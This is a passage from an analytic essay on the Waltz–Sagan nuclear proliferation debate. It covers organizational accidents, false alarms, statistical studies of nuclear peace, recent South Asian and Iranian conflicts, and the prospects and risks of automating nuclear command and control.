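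Waltz could answer that nobody attacked during these periods of weakness, and that an adversary would still have feared any weapons its attack missed. The American examples also support him, since both services eventually built what they had resisted. Sagan's evidence is strongest on how long the delays lasted and who ended them. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike force until the early 1980s, although Soviet leaders had threatened it in 1969. Technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution explain part of the wait. But the officers in charge of the missiles kept asking for more while doing little on their own to protect the ones they had. Effective camouflage and cave basing came only after Mao approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975.

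In June 1967, Egypt's air force flew defensive patrols and stood on alert at dawn, when it thought an Israeli attack most likely, and routinely stopped both at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45, when the planes had landed to refuel and the crews were at breakfast. The aircraft were parked wing-tip to wing-tip on the runways, and Israel destroyed most of them within hours. These were conventional forces, but President Nasser had publicly described them as a deterrent.

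### Why accidents may be normal

Waltz argued that states have every incentive to take good care of their nuclear weapons. The best support for his optimism comes from researchers who studied hazardous operations with unusually good safety records. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan fairly stated their view that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, 2019). Their recommendations include backup systems, learning from mistakes, and a strong safety culture among staff.

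Sagan contrasted this with Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Book Review*, a guide to the book for an Ohio University course, describes the accident. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because a leak of about a cup of water had caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed their valves two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that might have alerted the operators. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. The control panel showed whether the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed, so the operators thought it was shut while about a third of the coolant drained away.

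All this began within thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone, and that three of them had happened before.

From this he drew two conditions that make a system prone to such accidents. A system has *interactive complexity* when failures in separate parts can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm an earlier one has hidden connections of this kind. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one at the end, and anyone can see what has happened. A system has *tight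 coupling* when trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, the steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little time to stop and think.

When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine and get past the safeguards. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the way the system is built, though it may be very rare. One condition alone is not enough. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Universities are complex, but they can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision before much harm is done.

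His chart of industries and institutions puts nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in the same dangerous corner as nuclear power plants. Nuclear command is tightly coupled partly by design, because forces must be ready to retaliate promptly. The coupling has also become tighter. By Sagan's account, the superpowers had many hours to check a warning in the age of bombers, about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and less than ten minutes once missile submarines patrolled off their coasts in the 1970s.

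The events at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in October 1962 are a good example of interactive complexity. At the start of the Cuban crisis, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles there. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific, as scheduled. Arming the missiles was a sensible precaution, and the test was routine. Nobody in the responsible organizations considered that Soviet intelligence might learn about the warheads, see a missile leave the same base in the middle of a crisis, and take it for an attack.

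Perrow also found a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central control, since failures spread too fast for consultation and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires local control, since only operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He knew of no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

Saddam Hussein faced a nuclear-age version of this problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Fearing that an attack on Baghdad would cut off his orders, he authorized senior officers in advance to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had struck the city. The officers could have taken a broken communications link as evidence of such a strike. That January, American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials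 asked Washington about it.

### How safeguards cause failures

The usual response to unreliable parts is redundancy, meaning backups that take over when something fails. Redundancy helps less when a single cause can disable both a part and its backup, which is called a common-mode failure. If two warning devices each fail once in 1,000 trials, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million trials. If a power cut also disables both once in 10,000 trials, they fail together about 100 times as often. A third device exposed to the same power cut hardly helps. Each addition also makes the system harder to understand and may create new dangers.

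SAC's flights over Thule in Greenland show how this can happen. In the late 1950s the United States began building radars to detect Soviet missiles, including a station at Thule. If the link to the station went dead, SAC would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun. The air defense command therefore installed sensors at the base that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted more certainty and a means of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to watch the base. The bomber belonged to the airborne alert force and carried thermonuclear weapons.

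According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that the plane might crash and its weapons explode. An explosion could have silenced the radar, set off the sensors and destroyed the bomber at once, and each would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert in 1968 after a series of B-52 crashes, but SAC kept planning to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

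Sagan later applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to demands for more guards. Besides common-mode failures, he warned of social shirking, when each guard leaves the work to the others, and overcompensation, when people who feel safer take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggests further harms, including that guards could stop believing they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards and other sources as some evidence that these further harms occurred at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. He adds, and Sagan agrees, that more guards might still bring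 a substantial benefit, so a designer has to work out in each case whether redundancy will backfire.

### Blame, concealment and poor learning

Perrow's theory explains how accidents can happen even when everyone does their job reasonably well. Sagan adds that not everyone in a large organization has the same goals. Some leaders may put safety first, while other people care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. This helps explain why organizations build dangerous systems and add backups that do little for safety. A new backup lets leaders show that they are doing something, and it brings money and staff to whoever runs it.

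Divided interests also hinder learning. After an accident, senior officials have good reason to blame the operator, because doing so clears them and costs less than changing the procedures. Perrow describes how the operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for cutting back the water, although they had been trained to do so. Operators who expect to be blamed have good reason to report as little as possible. Sagan thinks that even a strong safety culture can make people protective of the organization's reputation and scornful of outside critics. At Malmstrom, concealment went as far as altering evidence.

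In each of the three American incidents of October 1962 (at Malmstrom, at Vandenberg and with the test tape about Tampa), higher authorities either did not hear of a serious safety problem or did not recognize it. The procedures did not change, and the commands repeated many of the same accident-prone operations in 1973, when American nuclear forces went on alert during the Arab–Israeli war. How close any of this came to causing a war is disputed, but either way the military failed to learn from the incidents.

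Rewarding people for safety does not always solve the problem either. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran the plant's safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

### Limits of calculation, divided interests and technical systems

The National Interest's review of the debate found an oddity in Sagan's position. If the trouble lies in how militaries manage the weapons, then well-managed weapons would be as stabilizing as Waltz says. This fairly describes the two men's common ground. Sagan argues that organizations of people will have great difficulty providing survivable, accident-proof forces under sensible control, not that such forces would fail to deter. His case therefore depends on what causes the difficulty, and there are three kinds of cause.

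*Limits of calculation* cause failures that the people responsible would have avoided if they had known the relevant facts and thought through their implications. Nobody at Vandenberg considered the warheads and the test launch together. The Soviet navy did not suspect that anyone could reach its cable. The Egyptian air force did not see its timetable as an enemy would.

*Divided interests* cause failures even when everyone understands the situation. The admirals who opposed Polaris knew what they were protecting, and so did whoever altered the evidence at Malmstrom. More information or a better computer would not have changed what they wanted. The military inclination towards preventive war comes partly from divided interests, since officers do not have to run the country they defeat, and partly from limits of calculation, since their training narrows what they consider.

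*Properties of the technical system* are features of the weapons, sensors and communications that would make safe operation hard for anyone in charge. They include short warning times, hidden connections between parts, and safeguards that a single event can disable. This category overlaps with limits of calculation, because a connection is hidden only from those who haven't worked it out. Sagan similarly writes that omniscient organizations could anticipate every way their systems might fail and fix the problems in advance. Short warning times don't overlap in this way, because they depend on how fast missiles fly and where the enemy puts them.

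The flights over Thule involved all three kinds. Better foresight might have kept an armed bomber away from the radar station, but SAC would still have wanted a warning source it controlled, and the radar and the explosion sensors would still have been at the same base.

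## What the nuclear record shows about accidents, decisions and luck

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that keeping bombers in the air with thermonuclear weapons on board need not make accidental war more likely, even if it causes more accidents, such as crashes, than keeping them on ground alert. A country with part of its force safely in the air can wait when a radar shows something odd. Its rival knows this, so the rival has less reason to fear a hasty attack and less reason to launch one.

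Schelling observed that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision to attack, so he wanted governments to address those decisions as well as prevent accidents. After a false alarm in a crisis, the decision depends heavily on *W*, the expected loss from waiting. Weapons that let a country do more damage by striking first increase *W* for its rival, because they make waiting look more dangerous. Schelling therefore thought that forces able to survive an attack offered more safety than faster warning.

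Alerts add to the danger. If two rivals both go on full alert after an incident, each is fairly safe while it stays on alert, but the first to stand down becomes vulnerable. Meanwhile, false alarms become more common and people take them more seriously. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021) gives an example from 5 November 1956, when Soviet forces were fighting in Hungary and British and French forces were at Suez. Within a short time, reports came in of 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British jet shot down there and unidentified aircraft over Turkey. The fighters turned out to be a few planes escorting the Syrian president home from Moscow. A technical fault had brought down the British jet, and the aircraft over Turkey were geese. People might not have connected the three reports on a quieter day.

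Schelling's distinction helps Waltz because it explains how many accidents could happen without an accidental war. It helps less with two of the cases Sagan found. The officers at Malmstrom had given themselves the power to decide. A crash at Thule would have looked very much like an attack, so even a careful leader could have decided wrongly.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile and then of four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought an American surprise attack would involve far more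 than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, the General Staff and the political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and radar evidence would have arrived while they were deciding. The Soviet Union also had submarines that could retaliate later. On this view the system worked, because it put an officer between the satellites and the missiles, and he caught the error.

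But much of what prevented a disaster that night was not part of the procedure. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even that the warning was real, and that his civilian education set him apart from colleagues who had learned to give and obey orders. Another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning up. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date, the kind of blame Sagan would expect.

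Which reading is right depends on what the Soviet leaders would have done with a report of an attack, and nobody knows. Petrov prevented a nuclear war if they would have launched, but only spared them a frightening fifteen minutes if they would have waited for the radars. The episode is therefore good evidence that the satellites were accident-prone, but weak evidence about how likely the whole system was to start a war by accident. It also supports Waltz in a way he did not stress. A mid-ranking officer, well below anyone entitled to order a launch, hesitated because he could see how much depended on avoiding a mistake.

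### Reliable organizations and normal accidents

Some organizations routinely get such judgement from their staff. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a utility that ran a nuclear power plant, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On the carriers, young crews with high turnover landed planes in quick succession on a short, moving deck, with very few serious accidents. Several people checked each step. When things got busy, authority passed from the highest-ranking person to whoever understood the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Researchers tell of a seaman whose commander publicly praised him for reporting that he had lost a tool on deck, although the ship had to send its planes elsewhere while the crew searched.

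High-reliability theory, the optimistic view that Sagan weighed against Perrow's, grew out of findings like these. A crew that shifts between central and local control also seems to avoid Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge.

Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear operations fitted Perrow's theory better than the Berkeley group's. La Porte objected that he and his Berkeley colleagues had described how a few organizations perform so well, and had never claimed that any organization could eliminate accidents. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Perrow holds that the rate of serious accidents in such systems can never be zero, and the Berkeley group holds that it can be very low.

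The nuclear record contains evidence for and against high-reliability theory. Tens of thousands of warheads have gone through decades of transport, maintenance and several plane crashes without a known accidental nuclear explosion, which supports the theory. Warning and command are a harder case because practice teaches less. A carrier crew lands planes thousands of times and sees at once whether it did so correctly. A warning crew gets drills and false alarms but has never had a real attack, so it can learn to dismiss false warnings without finding out whether it would recognize a true one. As the aftermath at Malmstrom suggests, secrecy and fear of blame may keep it from learning even from the alarms it does get.

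### Counting wars

Since single incidents can support either side, political scientists have also used statistics, usually comparing pairs of states year by year to see whether two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight each other than other pairs are. The raw totals look encouraging. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, finds that nuclear states made up under 4 percent of the world's countries on average after 1946 but took part in about 20 percent of its wars. Yet, apart from the fighting at Kargil in 1999, they did not fight those wars against each other.

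Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall sharply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars both become more likely when only one has them. He also found that nuclear states take more risks in minor disputes. This fits the stability–instability paradox, Glenn Snyder's idea from the 1960s that states feel freer to fight small wars when they feel safe from nuclear war.

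Rauchhaus's estimated effect is suspiciously large. According to Steward, Rauchhaus's 95 percent confidence interval implies that non-nuclear pairs are between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than nuclear pairs. Steward blames separation, a known problem that arises when the event under study never happens in one of the groups. If no nuclear pair in the data goes to war, the best-fitting estimate is an infinitely strong effect, so any finite number a program reports has little meaning.

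Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question using what they considered more appropriate methods, including Firth logistic regression, which shrinks extreme estimates and so gives a usable answer even when a group has no wars. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less belligerent in minor disputes. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

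"Not significantly less likely" does not mean that the weapons had no effect, because the data are too limited to show much either way. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, counted 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 years of observation between them, and 13,813 non-nuclear pairs, with 513,622. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary pair goes to war once in 5,000 years of observation. If nuclear weapons made no difference, one would expect about 0.2 wars among the nuclear pairs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 80 percent. But if the nuclear pairs all had a reason to fight, and such pairs go to war ten times as often with or without the weapons, the chance of seeing none would be only about 11 percent. The peaceful record is therefore stronger evidence of an effect if the nuclear pairs were likely to fight without the weapons.

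The findings therefore depend on the comparison group, and Bailo and Goldsmith think most studies chose a poor one. When researchers pool all pairs of countries, Botswana and Costa Rica count as much as India and Pakistan. Allies such as France and Britain count as evidence about nuclear deterrence, even though they would be unlikely to fight anyway. Nuclear pairs also have more conflict on average than other pairs, but this may be because countries with dangerous enemies want nuclear weapons.

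Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control instead. For each pair of countries, they combined other pairs into an artificial one that followed a similar course before the nuclear weapons arrived, then compared the two afterwards. They had enough data for only three pairs, India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States, and only one of these showed the rise in conventional conflict that the paradox predicts.

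Other results vary with the kind of conflict. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) finds that Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear states are bolder largely disappears under different assumptions, but that nuclear states are less likely to become targets in military disputes. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found something similar in international crises from 1945 to 2000: opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) reports that pairs of nuclear states are more likely to fight indirectly. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), a stronger incentive to strike first makes conventional war much less likely, which would mean that a stable nuclear balance makes conventional war more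 likely.

The best-supported finding is thus that opponents are somewhat warier of attacking a nuclear state. Even so, Steward lists Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina as countries that attacked nuclear states or their territories.

The historian Francis Gavin doubts that averages are the right goal in studying nuclear crises. In *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (Gavin, 2014), he objects to statistical work by Matthew Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig and Todd Sechser because it cannot explain the Soviet–American standoff of 1958–1962, the most dangerous nuclear crisis in history. He gives little weight to its ability to explain confrontations over Haiti or El Salvador. A list of crises also omits those that never began because a government was afraid to start them, which are the cases where deterrence would have worked best.

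Almost none of this work tests Sagan's theory, because the data cover whether a state has nuclear weapons, not how it manages them. Sanaei tried to fill the gap by estimating how likely each state's weapons are to go off without its leaders' permission. He found that states with looser control are less likely to become targets, but also less likely to respond in kind when challenged. He estimated the risk indirectly, so the result should be treated with caution. If it holds, leaders are careful partly because they do not trust their own organizations, and the organizational problems Sagan describes help explain the caution Waltz describes.

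### Seventy-seven quiet years

The Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949, and by 2026 there had been 77 years without a nuclear war. To see how much this proves, assume for simplicity that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of 77 years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
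|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

A yearly risk of 1 percent would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century, but would still leave a 46 percent chance of 77 years without one. The last row shows the conventional 95 percent upper limit, found by setting (1 − *p*)⁷⁷ equal to 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 0.038. By that standard, the record is surprising only if the risk is above roughly 4 percent a year. Steward likewise concludes that the history is compatible with one nuclear war per century.

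The 77 years without nuclear war are some evidence that the risk is low. A person who began by thinking yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now favor the lower one by about two to one. That is a small shift, given that a 0.1 percent risk would nearly vindicate Waltz and a 1 percent risk would be alarming.

The risk has not been constant. If most of it came in a few weeks, such as those of October 1962, we learn little from the years in between, and the number of useful observations is closer to the number of crises. Near misses can be used to argue that the risk is high or that it is low. Suppose there have been twenty alarms as serious as Petrov's. If each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all twenty was about 12 percent; if each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it was about 82 percent. A long list of near misses is therefore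 evidence that alarms are common and, to some degree, that something usually stops them from leading to war.

In *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf similarly did not expect the historical record alone to settle the debate, short of perhaps several nuclear wars. He thought scholars were wrong to treat Waltz and Sagan as competitors to be judged by who predicts more cases correctly. A theory that is right nineteen times out of twenty is excellent, but it is a poor guide to policy if the twentieth case is a nuclear war. He also argued that nuclear weapons can stabilize and destabilize at the same time, so a government faces a trade-off even if the stabilizing effect is stronger. He wanted the debate to include what a nuclear program does to a country's economy, health and politics.

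### South Asia and Iran

Cases since Waltz and Sagan's first joint edition test more specific claims. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought to drive them out but did not cross the line. More than 1,000 people died, which meets the usual definition of a war. Kargil therefore contradicts the strongest version of Waltz's historical claim, but not the narrower one about full-scale war.

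It is harder to say whether nuclear weapons explain India's restraint. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, credits nuclear deterrence. Bailo and Goldsmith describe a disagreement between Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly. Kapur cites the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Ganguly doubts that world opinion could have held back a government facing an angry public and an upcoming election. He infers that the government feared Pakistan's arsenal, though he concedes that no public statement proves this. People also still dispute how much Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew about his army's plan, which bears on Sagan's claims about civilian control.

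An accident in March 2022 closely fits Schelling's distinction. India mistakenly fired a cruise missile into Pakistan at a time when there was no crisis. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

Three years later, in April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. The strikes reached much deeper than the fighting at Kargil, and their targets included air bases. Fear of nuclear war apparently still limited the fighting once it was under way. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) expects nuclear weapons to keep both countries out of an all-out war. But he thinks deterrence between them is unstable, because they give nuclear weapons different roles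 and don't use their channels for dialogue in a crisis. In his view, they may need outsiders to help them stop. If so, fear limits how far the fighting goes but doesn't give either government a way to de-escalate.

The attacks on Iran concern Sagan's first requirement, that there be no preventive war while a state is still developing a bomb. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Both went to war with Iran again around the end of February 2026. The attacks show that the transition to a bomb can be as dangerous as Sagan feared, but they are not evidence that an existing arsenal fails to deter, because Iran had no nuclear weapon. Sagan's explanation fits less well. He expected officers to press for preventive war and civilians to resist, but elected leaders in both countries publicly argued for the attacks. Waltz expected that attackers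 would have to strike repeatedly, and the second war came within nine months of the first, although the attackers also had other aims.

Iran also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025, so Israel's nuclear arsenal evidently does not stop a country already under attack from hitting back. Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism* that the arsenal is useful in another way, because nuclear weapons can deter an enemy's powerful friends from intervening and so allow a state to fight an intense conventional war.

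### Other reasons for restraint

Many of these arguments depend on what leaders were thinking, which statistics can do little to show. Gavin pressed this point on Waltz and Sagan in a 2012 review of their third edition. According to the Wilson Center's *New Article by Senior Advisor Francis J. Gavin*, he urged them to revisit their assumptions in light of newly opened archives, and to give advice that allows for the uncertainty and time pressure policymakers face. He also suggested that the Cuban crisis might not have happened without nuclear weapons. That would complicate Waltz's favorite example, because the weapons would have caused the danger as well as making Kennedy and Khrushchev careful. Sagan and Waltz, who were old opponents, replied together in *Political Scientists and Historians in Search of the Bomb*.

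The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers a rival explanation for nuclear restraint that does not depend on fear of retaliation. She argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed after 1945, a shared sense that using these weapons first is illegitimate and immoral. The anti-nuclear movement and governments without nuclear weapons helped to build it, and the superpowers developed their own habits of restraint after the Cuban crisis. The two explanations differ most clearly when the enemy cannot retaliate in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither enemy had any. Fear of Soviet involvement might explain the restraint in Vietnam, but it hardly explains Iraq.

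The idea of a nuclear taboo also has problems. Joshua Schwartz argues that the taboo is a myth, because policymakers have seriously considered nuclear use several times and a real taboo would have stopped them from considering it. Sagan himself helped gather evidence against it when he surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel with Janina Dill and Benjamin Valentino. Majorities would endorse a nuclear strike if it were the most effective option, though support fell when more civilians would die. No nuclear state has yet had to choose between using its weapons and being destroyed by an invader, which would be the hardest test of the taboo.

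Leaders may also have held back in these wars for ordinary reasons, such as doubts about military usefulness or worry about allies, as Truman's advisers did over Korea. But if moral revulsion at killing on that scale restrained them even partly, then fear does not explain all the caution that Waltz attributed to it. Someone who feared retaliation as much as Kennedy did but felt no such revulsion would have less reason to hold back against an enemy who could not retaliate.

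## How much of nuclear command would stay with human organizations

Fear of retaliation, revulsion at mass killing and loyalty to one's own service are human motives. If a superintelligent AI replaced the organizations Sagan describes, most of his evidence would be only of historical interest. But if those organizations bought, trained, authorized and maintained the AI, they could still cause problems, though earlier and in different ways.

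### Which jobs the AI would take

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A superintelligent command would cover the last three and could easily take over planning as well. But force management includes training crews and deploying, maintaining and supplying the weapons, and much of this is physical work. Robots might do it one day, but until then people would still guard the warheads and repair the submarines.

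People would also have decided, before the AI took charge, what it should protect, what data to train it on, which tests it must pass and which networks it may use. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, the American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 separate systems on the ground, under the sea, in the air and in space. An AI put in charge of them would inherit whatever mistakes their owners had built in.

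The Soviet Union provides an early example of how an organization can bias a computer's assessments. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it built a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed the program selective data that tended to confirm Soviet officials' existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A superintelligence might notice that its data had been badly chosen, but it would still be working for the people who chose the data, on the task they had set.

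Human organizations would most likely lose the decision in the crisis but keep most of the decisions that come before it. That would remove some of the dangers Sagan describes, such as officers at a missile base giving themselves the power to launch. It would make others worse, because a peacetime mistake could go unnoticed until a crisis, with fewer people to catch it.

### Human control in late 2026

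As far as outsiders can tell, people still make every decision about nuclear use. Early warning is already semi-automated. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernizing its nuclear command system and so has to decide where AI belongs in it.

Observers disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighboring systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command. Kimball names no particular system, so the two may differ mainly in what they count as nuclear command. A commentary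 in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This offers some reassurance, but China had published these requests and would have good reason to keep a nuclear one secret.

All five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty, including Russia, have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

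Nuclear-armed states differ in how much of nuclear command they have promised to keep under human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, this includes the analysis that reaches a president as well as the order that goes out. The joint statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role, but it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

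Russia has a point about definitions. The Pentagon counts a human as "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorize a weapon's target, and as "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop it. Nuclear-armed states have agreed on no such definitions for nuclear command and are not negotiating any. Herbert Lin of Stanford, cited by the Modern War Institute, notes that it is often unclear whether the loop includes assessing early warnings. Governments have also backed away from stronger wording. Shanahan recalls that an early draft of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI contained the promise about nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention them. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command in resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025. But in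 November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements to turn the principle into working safeguards.

Putting a superintelligence in command would break all of these promises, but using one as an adviser might break none, even if no official ever disagreed with it.

### What Perimeter did and did not automate

Perimeter, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, is the closest thing to a precedent. In one version, a single officer sits in a bunker and apparently has a real choice. But Horowitz writes that in most accounts, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to launch. Commanders who receive an order that way have less choice. Some of this information comes from interviews in the early 1990s with Andrian Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, and Viktor Surikov.

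Some doubt that Perimeter was ever fully in service, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) state without qualification in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Moscow deployed it. Russia has reportedly kept it running since.

Waltz's reasoning suggests a case for such a system, since leaders who are sure that retaliation would follow their own deaths have less need to launch at the first alarm. Sagan's reasoning suggests examining the trigger, because a dead communications link can mean that the leadership is dead or that a cable has failed. Saddam Hussein's orders in 1991 had the same weakness. Perimeter was safer than those orders because it also needed signs of a nuclear explosion, but one accident could in principle produce both those signs and a dead link. Perimeter automated the middle of the process, leaving leaders to turn it on and officers to act on its output.

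The United States instead automated the delivery of the launch order. A human had to start its emergency message system, which then sent the order to commanders in the field. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have since argued that the country needs a dead hand of its own.

### When states would automate too much

Horowitz's theory is about the gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works. He expects this gap to pass through three stages.

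Early on, users trust an automated system too much. They stop looking for errors and leave judgements to the machine that they are better placed to make themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people who had none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Horowitz cites American Patriot missile units that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because their crews had false confidence in the system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

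Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which the technology is better than its users believe. Union generals in the American Civil War still preferred muzzle-loading rifles after breech-loaders had matured, which probably made their army less effective. Officials might similarly ignore a good nuclear warning system that could have exposed a false alarm. With more experience, users reach the third stage, calibration, in which their trust roughly matches the machine's performance.

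This is hard to apply to nuclear command because calibration needs feedback. Pilots find out every day whether an autopilot works, but no one has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train warning algorithms on simulations. Users could therefore believe they had reached the third stage while they were still in the first. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust might be useful in attack warning.

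His main prediction is that states that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike will be more tempted to automate, while states that trust their second-strike forces can keep AI out of the most dangerous jobs. He thinks Pakistan and North Korea are the most likely to automate. Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. By contrast, the American general responsible for the B-21 bomber said in 2016 that he liked having a man in the loop.

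Some evidence supports Horowitz's prediction. North Korea stated in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately", though this may describe standing orders to human officers rather than a machine. In crisis games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, players who fear a total breakdown of command often want to hand the launch decision to algorithms, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Her games are short and stressful, and the players did not have to work out how their machine would function, but the games do show that people under pressure easily feel the impulse Horowitz predicts.

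He also expects autocrats to take more risks with AI, because they distrust their own soldiers. AI Frontiers predicts the opposite, that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to hand decisions to anyone or anything else. Both could be right, since an autocrat may refuse to let a machine decide and still want one that carries out orders without question. Such a machine would remove the safeguard Waltz counted on in the case of Hitler, that subordinates would refuse orders.

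Horowitz's theory covers AI built for particular tasks and leaves out AI that could take on any problem. The theory would be incomplete for a superintelligence because his curve compares trust with effectiveness, and users could judge a superintelligence's abilities correctly but still be wrong about what it was trying to do.

### Whether automation makes threats more believable

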